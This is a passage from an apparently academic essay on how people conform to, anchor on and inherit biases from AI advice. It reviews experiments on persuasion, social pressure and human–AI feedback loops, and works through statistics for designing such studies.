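People may also notice that advice comes from an AI and trust it more, yet not change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, but donations were the same in all three conditions. This doesn't rule out influence, because some advisors could have raised donations while others lowered them. Randomly assigning each advisor to argue for a larger or smaller donation would reveal influence in both directions.

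In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisors with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less influence. People may have trusted the chatbot more, or the chatbot may have written better arguments, since the chatbots also gave more facts than the human advisors and justified their recommendations more often. Any comparison between a real person and a real AI has this problem, because the advice differs as well as the source.

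The same experiment tested trust more cleanly by telling some people that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in the outcome, which should have made the advice less credible. The disclosure didn't reduce the chatbot's influence. Its arguments may have been persuasive regardless of who provided it, or people may have paid little attention to the disclosure. Either way, the result is hard to explain if people follow an AI mainly because they think it is impartial.

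A human's involvement can also make an AI's advice more appealing. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment decisions, this appeal largely explained why customers benefited from having a human involved in an AI-based advisory service. A hospital that sends an AI's recommendation through a senior doctor may therefore increase the recommendation's influence without making it more accurate.

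### Social pressure on easy tasks

The dot and investment tasks are uncertain enough that following an AI can be reasonable. To isolate social pressure, it helps to use a task people can do without help, as Asch did with his lines. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) did this in four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers classified images, which people could do perfectly without support, yet substantial percentages followed an AI's wrong recommendations.

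As with Asch's lines, coincidence is a poor explanation. Ordinary informational conformity is also less plausible than on a hard task, because the workers could see the right answer. Liel and Zalmanson propose that the workers felt normative pressure from the legitimacy that algorithms have in a workplace or society. They measured this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI and found that it partially mediated the overreliance, meaning that it statistically accounted for part of the link between the AI's wrong recommendation and the worker's wrong answer.

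This is probably the best evidence that people can feel social pressure to agree with an AI, but it is weaker than a randomised comparison because researchers can't assign discomfort at random. A worker who suspects that the AI has detected something in the image will also feel uneasy about contradicting it, but that unease comes from informational influence. The mediation analysis can't distinguish this worker from one who knows the AI is wrong but worries about the consequences of overriding it.

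Workers may also follow a wrong recommendation because they barely look at the image. This saves attention and involves neither considered trust in the AI nor fear of disapproval. Liel and Zalmanson found that people conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. That result fits the attention explanation well, because people look more carefully when a mistake matters. It also fits normative pressure, if the harm from a mistake outweighs the discomfort of disagreeing. Anchoring explains the result less well, at least if incentives affect anchoring as little as the wheel experiment suggested.

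Crowd-workers have a practical reason to feel pressure. Many jobs are open only to workers with a high approval rate on earlier work. Tsuchiya and Baba required at least 95%. A worker may guess that the employer who supplied the AI will reject answers that contradict it. The pressure then comes from the employer, and is indirect in roughly the sense Deutsch and Gerard meant when they discussed measuring instruments.

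An experimenter could test for social pressure by giving everyone the same AI with the same stated accuracy. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that it is the employer's official system, and the other half that it is a prototype the employer may discard. If people followed the official system more, its official status would be the likely reason. Without the stated accuracy, people might assume that an official system makes fewer mistakes, and the experiment would be measuring trust again.

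### Several AIs at once

If AIs exert social pressure, a unanimous group of them might exert more. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people relied too much on AIs that largely agreed, and that a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. This looks like what happens in human groups, but we would also expect it from informational conformity, where people take agreement as evidence that an answer is right.

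Suppose two answers are equally likely beforehand, and three AIs are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If all three agree, the probability that they are right is

0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343/0.370 = 93%

If one disagrees, the probability that the other two are right is

(0.7² × 0.3)/(0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.147/0.210 = 70%

When one of three AIs disagrees with the other two, its answer cancels out one of theirs, leaving the evidence of a single AI. Someone who feels no social pressure should therefore be much less inclined to follow two AIs out of three than all three.

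The AIs in this study were in fact 70% accurate. They were simple prediction models, and a language model turned the reasons for their predictions into sentences. But they had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably not independent, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than the calculation implies. This may also be why people were more accurate with a small panel than with a single AI but gained nothing more from a larger one. If the errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five, but the last two add much less if the AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

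Tsuchiya and Baba randomised the number of AIs but not how much they agreed. The models would agree more often about people whose profiles pointed clearly one way. A participant who misjudged such a profile at first might well have corrected the mistake on a second look, without any advice. Some of the apparent effect of agreement could therefore come from the second look itself. Randomly choosing which models' answers to show for each profile would remove this problem.

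They also tested whether the AIs became more influential when they seemed more human. A more human-like presentation made the AIs seem more useful and more like agents in some tasks, but it didn't increase conformity pressure on average. If the conformity was normative and people respond to human-like AIs as they do to people, the pressure should have increased. Together with the low ratings of felt pressure, this suggests that informational influence accounted for most of the conformity in that experiment. However, the participants worked online with no colleagues watching, so normative pressure had little chance to appear.

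### Robots and private answers

Experiments with robots and other artificial agents suggest something similar. In the studies that Riva and colleagues review, people tended not to conform to these agents when a task had a clear answer, but conformed more often when it was ambiguous. In one of these studies, by Lucas and colleagues, people ranked ten artworks by importance and then discussed the ranking with an artificial agent. They changed their answers when the agent used informational tactics, but normative tactics had no effect.

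Liel and Zalmanson's crowd-workers seem to be an exception, since they followed an AI on tasks with clear answers. The difference may be that they were doing paid work, where a worker may see the platform's AI as part of the employer's instructions, while a robot in a laboratory has no authority over anyone. But crowd-workers are also in a hurry, and inattention would explain the exception just as well.

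Comparing public and private answers should help to settle this. In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, people who had gone along with an AI aloud almost never changed their answer on a private form. They might have repeated their spoken answers to be consistent, but people who had agreed aloud with the human majority often did change theirs, so the desire for consistency can't have been very strong in general.

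A better design assigns different people to answer in public or in private, as Deutsch and Gerard did with their partitions. The experimenter also has to decide whom the answers are private from, because people may care about the disapproval of a manager who reads the log even if they don't care about the AI's. For example, the experimenter could tell a random half of the workers that their manager will see every time they override the AI, and the other half that nobody can trace their answers. If 20% follow a wrong recommendation when the manager can see it and 8% when nobody can, normative pressure plausibly accounts for the 12-point difference.

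Even this comparison may not fully isolate social pressure, because people may put in less effort when nobody can trace their answers. They could then copy the AI more often, which would hide some of the effect of removing the pressure. Measuring how long they look at each image and how often they make mistakes without the AI would show whether effort had changed.

### Combining the three tests

No single test separates all the explanations, but a combination of results is more informative. The table shows the most natural interpretation of several combinations.

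| Openly worthless advice | Same advice, more credible label | Answers become private | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull remains | No change | No change | Anchoring |
| Pull disappears | Pull grows | No change | Trust in the source |
| Pull disappears | No change | Pull disappears | Social pressure |
| Pull shrinks | Pull grows | No change | Anchoring and trust |
| Pull disappears | No change | No change | Persuasion by the content, or equal trust in both sources |

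The last row is ambiguous, and the investment experiments could belong there or in the first row, since they included neither worthless advice nor a comparison of public and private answers. To separate persuasion from trust, an experimenter could remove the AI's reasons and show only its recommendation. If people no longer moved toward the recommendation, the reasons had probably persuaded them, but if they still did, they were probably relying on the source.

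A label's effect is also ambiguous if it changes both the AI's credibility and its authority. Calling an AI "the hospital's approved system" may make doctors think that it is more accurate or that they will have to explain any disagreement. If the label increased the AI's influence only when answers could be traced to individual doctors, authority would be the better explanation. An equal increase when answers were private would favour trust.

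The tests can also mislead when someone has more than one reason to follow the AI, each enough on its own. Suppose 30% of doctors copy a wrong recommendation, and each of them both trusts the AI and fears having to justify an override. They would still copy it out of fear if the experimenter only discredited the AI, and out of trust if the experimenter only made their answers private. Either test alone would suggest that the reason it removed didn't matter. The experimenter needs a group that gets both changes, because only in that group would these doctors stop copying.

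## What if people already lean the way the AI points?

An AI's influence is hardest to detect when people already err in the direction the AI points, because their answers resemble the AI's before they see its suggestion.

In the dots example, the correct answer is 50, and people who see only the dots answer 60 on average. Suppose their answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, and everyone who sees a suggestion moves 30% of the way toward it (*w* = 0.3). A suggestion of 70, in the direction of their bias, raises the average to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 63. A suggestion of 40, against their bias, lowers it to 54. A suggestion of 60 leaves it at 60, even though people follow the AI just as much.

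The influence of the AI's suggestion of 60 shows only in the spread of answers. Someone who would have answered 50 now answers 53, and someone who would have answered 70 now answers 67, so the standard deviation falls from 10 to 7.

The number of people an experiment needs depends on how large a difference it has to detect:

people per group = 7.85 × (variance in one group + variance in the other)/(difference)²

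The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. Comparing a group that sees 70 with one that sees no suggestion requires 7.85 × (100 + 49)/3² = 130 people per group. For a suggestion of 40, the difference is 6 points instead of 3, so 33 people per group are enough. For a suggestion of 60, no number of people would reveal a difference in averages.

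The AI's influence is hard to see here because its suggestion is close to people's own answers. A suggestion of 50 would move the average by the same 3 points as a suggestion of 70, even though 50 goes against the bias. But an AI that shares people's bias will usually suggest something near what they already think, so its influence will usually be hard to see.

Comparing the spread of answers between groups can help. If the answers follow a bell curve, detecting a fall in spread from 10 to 7 takes roughly 65 people per group. But the spread also depends on how people use the suggestion. The table compares a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way toward the AI's suggestion with one in which 30% of people copy it and the rest ignore it.

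| Suggestion | Average answer | Standard deviation if everyone moves 30% | Standard deviation if 30% copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 63 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 7 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 54 | 7 | 12.4 |

If people copy the AI, a suggestion of 70 hardly changes the spread, and one of 40 increases it. So a stable spread is not good evidence that people ignored the AI. A smaller spread doesn't prove influence either, unless the experimenter can rule out that people with the AI looked at the dots more carefully.

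### A choice that most people already make

The problem is worse when people choose between options. Suppose 90% of people would choose option X unaided, and 30% copy whatever the AI recommends. If the AI recommends X, the share choosing it rises to 0.7 × 90% + 30% = 93%. If the AI recommends the alternative, the share choosing X falls to 0.7 × 90% = 63%. The same amount of copying changes the result by 3 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

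The variance of a yes-or-no choice is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who choose the option. To detect the effect of agreeing advice, each group needs

7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.93 × 0.07)/0.03² ≈ 1,350 people

and to detect the effect of opposing advice, it needs

7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.63 × 0.37)/0.27² ≈ 35 people.

When the AI's advice agrees with the way people already lean, an experiment with 200 people per group would have a power of only 19% if 30% of people copy the AI. It would find no effect 81% of the time, compared with 95% of the time if nobody copies. Because these rates are so similar, a null result would be only weak evidence against herding. A reader who initially thought the two cases equally likely should still give herding a probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.95), or 46%. If the advice opposed people's leaning, the same experiment would almost never miss the effect,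 so a null result would be strong evidence against herding.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran experiments whose results look much like this example. People diagnosed a made-up disease by judging whether fictional tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave the right diagnosis for most samples, but always gave the wrong one for samples with 40% dark cells. In the second experiment, with 199 people, those working alone judged 94% of these samples correctly, and those with the AI judged 65% correctly. The same drop would result if people switched about 31% of their correct answers to the AI's wrong ones.

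The samples where the AI was wrong show that people relied on it a good deal. A researcher who had only the samples with 60% dark cells, where the AI was right, might well conclude that people hardly used it, because the error rate was 2% without the AI and close to zero with it.

### Three groups instead of two

When judges are biased, the natural design is to assign them at random to three groups. One group sees no suggestion, one sees a suggestion that agrees with the bias, and one sees a suggestion that goes against it. All three groups should judge the same questions in the same order over the same period.

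The two groups that see suggestions are enough to measure the average weight people give the AI. In the dots example, the two groups' answers differ by 9 points and their suggestions by 30, so the weight is 9/30, or 0.3.

The experimenter can use the no-suggestion group to test whether people accept welcome advice more readily than unwelcome advice. This group's average takes the place of a first estimate in calculating a separate weight of advice for each suggestion. The weight is (63 − 60)/(70 − 60) = 0.3 for the suggestion of 70 and (54 − 60)/(40 − 60) = 0.3 for the suggestion of 40, so these people are equally receptive to both. The table compares them with people who move halfway toward advice that fits their bias and a fifth of the way toward advice that doesn't.

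| | Average without a suggestion | Average after 70 | Average after 40 | Weight from 70 and 40 alone | Weight on 70 | Weight on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally receptive | 60 | 63 | 54 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| More receptive to welcome advice | 60 | 65 | 56 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Without the no-suggestion group, the two kinds of people would look the same, because the difference between the groups that see 70 and 40 is 9 points for both. The distinction matters because an AI that errs in both directions would make the second kind of people more biased, since its high suggestions would raise their answers more than its low ones would lower them.

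In this example, distinguishing a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.2 takes roughly 110 people per group, and detecting a difference of only 0.1 would take well over 1,000 per group. About two thirds of the uncertainty comes from the no-suggestion group, because both weights depend on its average, so it makes sense to assign more people to that group than to the others.

One flaw in using 70 and 40 is that 40 is twice as far from people's average of 60, and people tend to give distant advice less weight whichever side it is on. The experimenter could use 80 and 40, which are both 20 points from 60, but then the welcome suggestion is wrong by 30 points and the unwelcome one by only 10. When people are biased, two suggestions on opposite sides of their average can't be equally far from it and also equally far from the truth.

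Using several suggestions on each side makes this less of a problem. The experimenter can compare 50 with 70 and 40 with 80, so that both suggestions in each pair are equally far from people's average. The unwelcome suggestion in each pair is still closer to the truth, which may make it more convincing to people who look at the dots again. This would make a preference for welcome advice harder to detect, so finding one anyway would be stronger evidence for it.

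"With the bias" also describes the group rather than every person in it. If unaided answers are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, about one person in six would answer above 70, and a suggestion of 70 would be lower than what those people would have said. An experimenter could instead group people by their own earlier answers, but an extreme first answer is partly due to chance, so some people would be put in the wrong group.

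### Ceilings and the choice of scale

When 90% of people already choose X, advice to choose X can add at most 10 percentage points, while advice against it can remove up to 90. If 30% of the people who disagree with the advice switch to follow it, agreeing advice shifts the total by 3 points and opposing advice by 27. An experimenter who compared only those point changes might wrongly conclude that people prefer to be contradicted.

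Dividing the shift in people's choices by the room for change removes this illusion. A shift of 3 points out of a possible 10 and a shift of 27 out of a possible 90 are both 30%, which is the share of people who copy the AI.

Many researchers would instead use logistic regression, which works with odds. The odds of choosing X are 9 to 1 without advice, 13.3 to 1 with agreeing advice and 1.7 to 1 with opposing advice. Agreeing advice multiplies the odds by about 1.5, while opposing advice divides them by about 5.3. On this scale, opposing advice again looks stronger, although the same share of people copied in both groups.

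The right scale depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know how many decisions will change should use percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether people are equally willing to follow both kinds of advice needs a scale on which equal willingness gives equal numbers, and choosing one requires an assumption about how people use advice. The share of available room fits if some people copy the AI and others ignore it, but it fits less well if the AI makes everyone slightly more inclined toward an option. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the data, because switching scales can create or remove an asymmetry.

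It is often easier to avoid the ceiling by asking questions that people disagree on more. The table shows how many people each group needs if 30% of people copy the AI.

| Share choosing X unaided | Share with agreeing advice | People per group | Share with opposing advice | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 167 | 35% | 167 |
| 75% | 82.5% | 463 | 52.5% | 68 |
| 90% | 93% | 1,353 | 63% | 35 |

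If 75% of people already favour one option, rather than 90%, the sample needed to test advice that agrees with them is two thirds smaller, and people still have a clear bias. Asking how confident people are also helps, because someone who already favours an option can go from 70% to 85% sure of it without changing their choice.

### Finding the bias and keeping track of it

The experimenter has to know which way people err before deciding which suggestions match their bias. The usual way to find out is a pretest in which other people from the same population answer the questions unaided. Intuition is a poor substitute because it can get the direction wrong. If the experimenter assumed that people overestimate the percentage of red dots when they actually underestimate it, the suggestions labelled "with the bias" would be against it, and the conclusion about welcome advice would be backwards.

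A pretest tends to exaggerate the bias on the questions that look most biased. Suppose the true biases across many questions average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 points. Twenty-five people answer each question, and the standard deviation of their answers is 10, so the measured bias has a standard error of 2. A question with a measured bias of 10 points would then have a true bias of about 8 on average, since 16/(16 + 4) of the variance in measured biases comes from differences in true bias. The experimenter should use the pretest to choose the questions, but estimate the bias from the no-suggestion group in the main experiment.

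A bias can also fade as people practise. Suppose people start at 60, but after 100 screens they would average 54 without any AI. If the AI suggests 70 and they give it a weight of 0.3, they answer 0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 70 = 58.8. This is 1.2 points below their own earlier answers, so the AI seems to have lowered their estimates. In fact it has raised them by 4.8 points, because people with the same practice and no AI would average 54. Neither a pretest nor a baseline measured before the AI appears can provide this comparison, so the no-suggestion group has to continue for as long as the others.

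### An AI trained on slightly biased people

The fading of a bias matters for one of the best-known experiments on this subject. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

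They then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The slight lean in the answers helped the program predict them, especially where they were otherwise noisy. When they trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point lean, it reproduced that lean. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it called every set more sad, because the labels contained no other pattern to learn.

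Fifty new people judged faces alone for 150 trials and then with this AI for 300. On each trial with the AI, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. They changed it on 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed. In a separate experiment without a partner, people changed only 4% of their answers, so the tendency to change an answer on a second look explains little of this.

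More importantly, the answers people gave *before* seeing the AI's also shifted toward its lean. They chose "more sad" on 49.9% of the trials they did alone and on 56.3% of the trials with the AI. By the last block, the figure was 61.4%, about three quarters of the way from their own rate to the AI's. People had evidently learned the AI's lean and begun to apply it to new faces.

Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop in which AI amplifies human bias. A slight bias in one group of people did reach a second group in a larger form, but the second group had almost no bias left when they began interacting with the AI. They had chosen "more sad" 52% of the time in their first block of trials, but 49% in the later ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an AI affects people who still lean the same way as the AI.

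The design separates the AI's influence from a bias that might have returned on its own. Another 50 people went through the same procedure with answers from human partners, and their rate stayed near 51%. But no version of the AI leaned toward happiness, so we can't tell whether people's original bias made them learn faster from the AI that leaned toward sadness.

The experiment also suggests that an AI's agreement makes people less likely to reconsider their answers, an effect that averages don't show. People changed only 0.3% of their answers when the AI agreed with them, compared with 4% when they had no partner. An AI that shares people's bias may therefore do some of its harm by discouraging corrections they would otherwise have made, although people without a partner made few corrections in this task.

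In another of their experiments, 120 participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. They had no reliable bias at first. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their later estimates by about 2 points, although they answered each time before seeing its figure. An algorithm whose errors were the same size on average but didn't lean either way had no such effect, so the lean must have caused the increase. This design isolates the AI's influence well, but only by removing prior bias.

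Their closest test of the same-direction case was an experiment on images. People repeatedly chose which of six faces, one from each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes, most likely belonged to a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time, about twice as often as chance. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, and afterward chose the white man 38% of the time. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

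People in this experiment already leaned the AI's way, and comparison with the group that saw patterns shows that the increase wasn't drift. The experiment also needed a third group, shown mostly black women as financial managers, to test whether people learn as readily from images that contradict their expectations.

### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute also tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after it is gone. In their second experiment, people who had worked with the AI misjudged 18% of the critical samples once it was off, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. Those who had worked with the AI also tended to extend its error to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never advised them.

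In the third experiment, people who began with the AI misjudged 37% of the critical samples while using it and 33% after it was turned off. People who began alone misjudged 7%, then 37% with the AI, so first doing the task well without help did not visibly reduce their errors once they had it.

This design isolates the AI's influence well. Some participants worked without the AI, and a random draw determined whether a majority of dark cells meant disease or no disease for each person. A general preference for answering "diseased" therefore can't explain the errors. But the unaided participants were nearly always right, so the AI was contradicting a correct judgment. The experiments are a good test of whether people follow advice that goes against what they think, but they provide little evidence about advice that fits an existing bias.

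In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) replicated the result with 243 people. This time the AI erred on samples with 60% dark cells. People misjudged 35% of these samples with the AI, compared with 4% unaided. After the AI was turned off, those who had used it still misjudged 24%, compared with 6% for those who had not. A warning that AI systems can be biased barely reduced errors while the AI was on (to 32%), but people who had read it misjudged only 15% afterwards.

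They also checked whether people follow an AI more readily when it errs toward finding disease. Someone in doubt might prefer a false alarm to a missed illness, and so be more willing to accept advice to call a sample diseased. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people had made more errors when the AI's mistakes were false alarms. But in the replication, the effect of having the AI did not reliably depend on whether its mistakes were false alarms or missed cases.

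Their experiments also allow a rough comparison between AI errors that match people's existing bias and errors that oppose it. People seem to overestimate dark cells slightly, perhaps because dark cells stand out. In the 2023 experiments, the AI erred in the same direction, mistaking a minority of dark cells for a majority. In the 2026 replication, it erred in the opposite direction, mistaking a majority for a minority. Yet people with the AI misjudged 35% of the critical samples in both the second 2023 experiment and the replication, which was 29 and 31 percentage points more than without it, respectively.

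This is no evidence that people preferred errors that fitted their bias. But the comparison is between different experiments with different participants, so it was not randomised. The bias was also very small, causing perhaps a few percent of answers to be wrong. People may prefer advice that fits their bias only when that bias is much stronger.

### Is welcome advice easier to accept?

Stereotypes are a stronger kind of lean. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they tended to follow a prediction of low performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. Selective adherence did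 not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, run soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

People may follow such advice more often without being more receptive to it. Suppose that without advice, 30% of people would rate the minority teacher poorly and 20% would rate an equally good majority teacher poorly. If people are then advised to rate the teacher poorly, and one in five of those who would not have done so change their minds in both cases, the rates rise to 44% and 36%. People's ratings match the advice 8 percentage points more often for the minority teacher, although they were equally receptive to the advice about both. The gap between the teachers even shrinks, from 10 points to 8.

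Comparing algorithmic with expert advice doesn't solve this problem, because people bring the same stereotype to both. The experimenter needs a control group that rates each teacher without advice. If the gap between the two teachers' ratings were larger with advice than without it, selective adherence would explain the result better than prejudice alone. The distinction also matters for remedies, because removing the algorithm would do little about a prejudice people already had.

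*Effective but untrustworthy* (Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, Cognitive Science Society, 2025) came closer to the three-group design. The researchers showed 512 people in Japan images much like Vicente and Matute's and asked whether more than half of each image was dark. People judged 82 images alone, then the same images with an AI, then alone again. A randomly chosen fifth of the participants had an accurate AI. For the rest, the AI answered "more than half" whenever the dark share exceeded a cutoff of 40%, 45%, 55% or 60%.

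For each person, the researchers estimated the dark share at which answers switched from "less than half" to "more than half". An unbiased person would switch at 50%. Before the AI appeared, people typically switched at around 48%, so they slightly overestimated darkness. The table shows what happened with each AI, including accuracy on the hardest images.

| Dark share at which the AI switched | Direction of the AI's error | Dark share at which people switched | Accuracy on hard images |
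|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | With the bias | 44.3% | 51% |
| 45% | With the bias | 46.2% | 62% |
| 50% | None | 48.0% | 76% |
| 55% | Against the bias | 49.4% | 74% |
| 60% | Against the bias | 49.2% | 70% |

People were randomly assigned to a version of the AI, so the difference between the groups was clearly due to the AI's influence. People's own switching point differed by 3.2 percentage points between those given the AI that switched at 45% and those given the one that switched at 55%, about a third of the 10-point gap between the AIs. AI errors that went against people's bias largely cancelled it, while errors in the same direction as the bias made people much less accurate.

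It is harder to say whether people accepted the welcome errors more readily. The AIs that switched at 40% and 55% can be compared because both were about 7 points from where people started. People with the 40% AI moved about 3 points toward it, from 47.3 to 44.3. If people with the 55% AI also started at around 48, as random assignment makes likely, they moved only about 1.6 points toward it. People would then have given welcome advice a weight of roughly 0.4 and unwelcome advice a weight of roughly 0.2.

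But nobody did the second round without an AI. If people's switching point would have fallen by 0.7 points without an AI, then the AI moved each group by about 2.3 points, and the asymmetry disappears. If practice would instead have reduced their bias, the asymmetry is larger than it looks. Each average also has a margin of error of about 1 point, so chance alone could account for much of the difference between the groups. A sixth group without an AI would have removed most of the doubt.

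Shirasuna and colleagues did find that the more people had overestimated darkness on their own, the more they trusted an AI that overestimated it and the less they trusted one that underestimated it. These correlations were between 0.41 and 0.51 in size. People with the strongest bias therefore tended to put the most trust in the AI that made it worse, which is understandable if they didn't know they were biased.

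The paper also argues that an accurate AI isn't always the most useful one. In its simulation, the true value is 50. Someone whose own estimate is 60 and who gives the AI half of the weight ends at 55 if the AI suggests 50, but at 50 if it suggests 40. With the weight of 0.3 from the dots example, an accurate suggestion leaves them at 57, and the AI would have to suggest about 27 to bring them to 50.

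The arithmetic is right, but designing an AI this way is risky. Anyone who copied the 27 would be wrong by 23 points, and someone without the bias would become less accurate by listening to the AI. In the experiment, the accurate AI also produced the highest accuracy, though the AI that switched at 55% came close.

### When people have also seen last year's figure

A bias sometimes has a known source, such as an old figure that people saw before the AI's suggestion. For example, analysts might estimate what percentage of a company's customers will renew their contracts. Last year 70% renewed, but the true figure this year is 50%. Analysts who haven't seen last year's figure answer 50% on average, and those who have seen it answer 60%. If an AI then also suggests 70% to those who have seen it, they may answer too high because of last year's figure, the AI or both.

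The experimenter can separate the two by crossing them, which means randomising both whether people see last year's figure and what the AI suggests. This gives six groups. If people move 30% of the way toward any suggestion, their average answers are:

| | No suggestion | AI suggests 70 | AI suggests 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's figure hidden | 50 | 56 | 47 |
| Last year's figure shown (70) | 60 | 63 | 54 |

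The suggestion of 70 raises answers by 6 points when last year's figure is hidden and by 3 when people have seen it. People gave the AI a weight of 0.3 in both rows (6/20 and 3/10), and the effect shrank only because last year's figure had already brought them closer to 70. A standard analysis would report an interaction, meaning that the effect of the suggestion depends on whether people saw last year's figure, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that seeing the figure made people more resistant to the AI.

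The better test is whether the difference between the two suggestions changes. People who see 70 answer 9 points higher than those who see 40, whether or not they know last year's figure. A different gap in the bottom row would be evidence that the old figure changes how people use the AI, and the individual averages would help to explain how:

- If people treat the AI's 70 as confirmation of last year's figure, they might give it a weight of 0.5 and answer 65. Those who see 40 still answer 54, so the gap grows to 11.
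- If people suspect that the AI merely repeated last year's figure, they might give its 70 a weight of 0.1 and answer 61. The gap shrinks to 7.
- If the old figure makes people less interested in any advice, they might give both suggestions a weight of 0.1 and answer 61 and 58. The gap shrinks to 3.

In the last two cases, people who see 70 give the same answer, so only the group that sees 40 can tell them apart.

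Testing for an interaction of this kind takes a large sample. Detecting the 9-point gap between suggestions takes about ten people per group, but detecting an increase in that gap from 9 to 11 points takes about 340 people in each of the four groups that see a suggestion. An experiment large enough to show that people follow an AI can therefore be far too small to show whether an old figure changes how much they follow it.

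Lee, Woo and colleagues studied a realistic version of this situation in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* They had 257 business students in South Korea rate the credit of 30 anonymous companies on a 20-point scale. The students gave a first estimate, saw an AI's rating, and could then revise their own. In one experiment, they based their first estimate only on information about the company. In the other, they also saw the company's rating from the previous year before making that estimate.

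Students accepted the AI's advice and revised their estimate in 36% of cases without last year's rating and in 30% with it. They were more likely to revise the further the advice was from their first estimate, but this tendency was weaker when they had last year's rating. Those who revised also stayed relatively closer to their first estimate when the advice was far from it.

These results fit the idea that an old figure competes with the AI, but the study's design can't establish it. Every student got AI advice, so no group shows how last year's rating affects revised estimates without the AI. The AI's rating was also its real prediction, not one randomly set high or low, so it would tend to agree with last year's rating when a company's credit had changed little. A student who moved toward one would then be moving toward the other.

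For about half of the students, the AI had also learned from users' first estimates, which could have given it some of their bias. Last year's rating is also useful information, because a company's credit often changes slowly. Students who had it may have revised less because their first estimates were already better, rather than because of anchoring. To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues would have had to randomise both last year's rating and the direction of the AI's advice, and have some students revise their estimates without any advice.

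## When is following the AI a mistake?

Whether people follow an AI too much depends on how accurate the AI is, how accurate they are without it, and whether they and the AI tend to make the same errors.

### The best weight on the AI

Suppose a person estimates the percentage of red dots on many screens. Their estimates are right on average, with a typical error (standard deviation) of σH. The AI's estimates are also right on average, with a typical error of σA. If the person gives the AI a weight of *w*, the error in their final answer is (1 − *w*) times their own error plus *w* times the AI's. When the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the final error is

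(1 − *w*)²σH² + *w*²σA²

This is smallest where (1 − *w*)σH² = *w*σA², which gives

best weight = σH²/(σH² + σA²)

If the person's typical error is 10 points and the AI's is 5, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. If the AI's typical error is 20, the best weight is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. Someone who moves halfway to the AI's estimate gives it too little weight in the first case and too much in the second.

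A person and an AI who look at the same screen will often make similar errors. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance gains a term, 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσHσA, and the formula becomes

best weight = (σH² − ρσHσA)/(σH² + σA² − 2ρσHσA)

If the person's typical error is 10, the AI's is 5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI's estimate is (100 − 25)/(125 − 50) = 1, so the person should copy the AI. Their own estimate would be useful if they had nothing else, but combining it with the AI's can't improve on the AI's alone.

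| Person's typical error | AI's typical error | Correlation | Best weight on the AI | Final error at best weight | Final error at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

In the second row, a person who moves halfway to the AI's estimate would have done better to ignore it. In the first and third rows, moving halfway improves on the person's own estimate, but copying the AI would have been better still. Shared errors are a reason to discount whichever source is less accurate, whether that is the AI or the person. If both are equally accurate, the best weight on each is 0.5 at any error correlation below 1.

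These formulas assume that neither side has a baseline bias. Suppose instead that the true percentage is 50, people average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the AI averages 70 with a standard deviation of 5. If the random parts of their errors are unrelated, the average squared error of the final answer is

(10 + 10*w*)² + 100(1 − *w*)² + 25*w*² = 200 + 225*w*²

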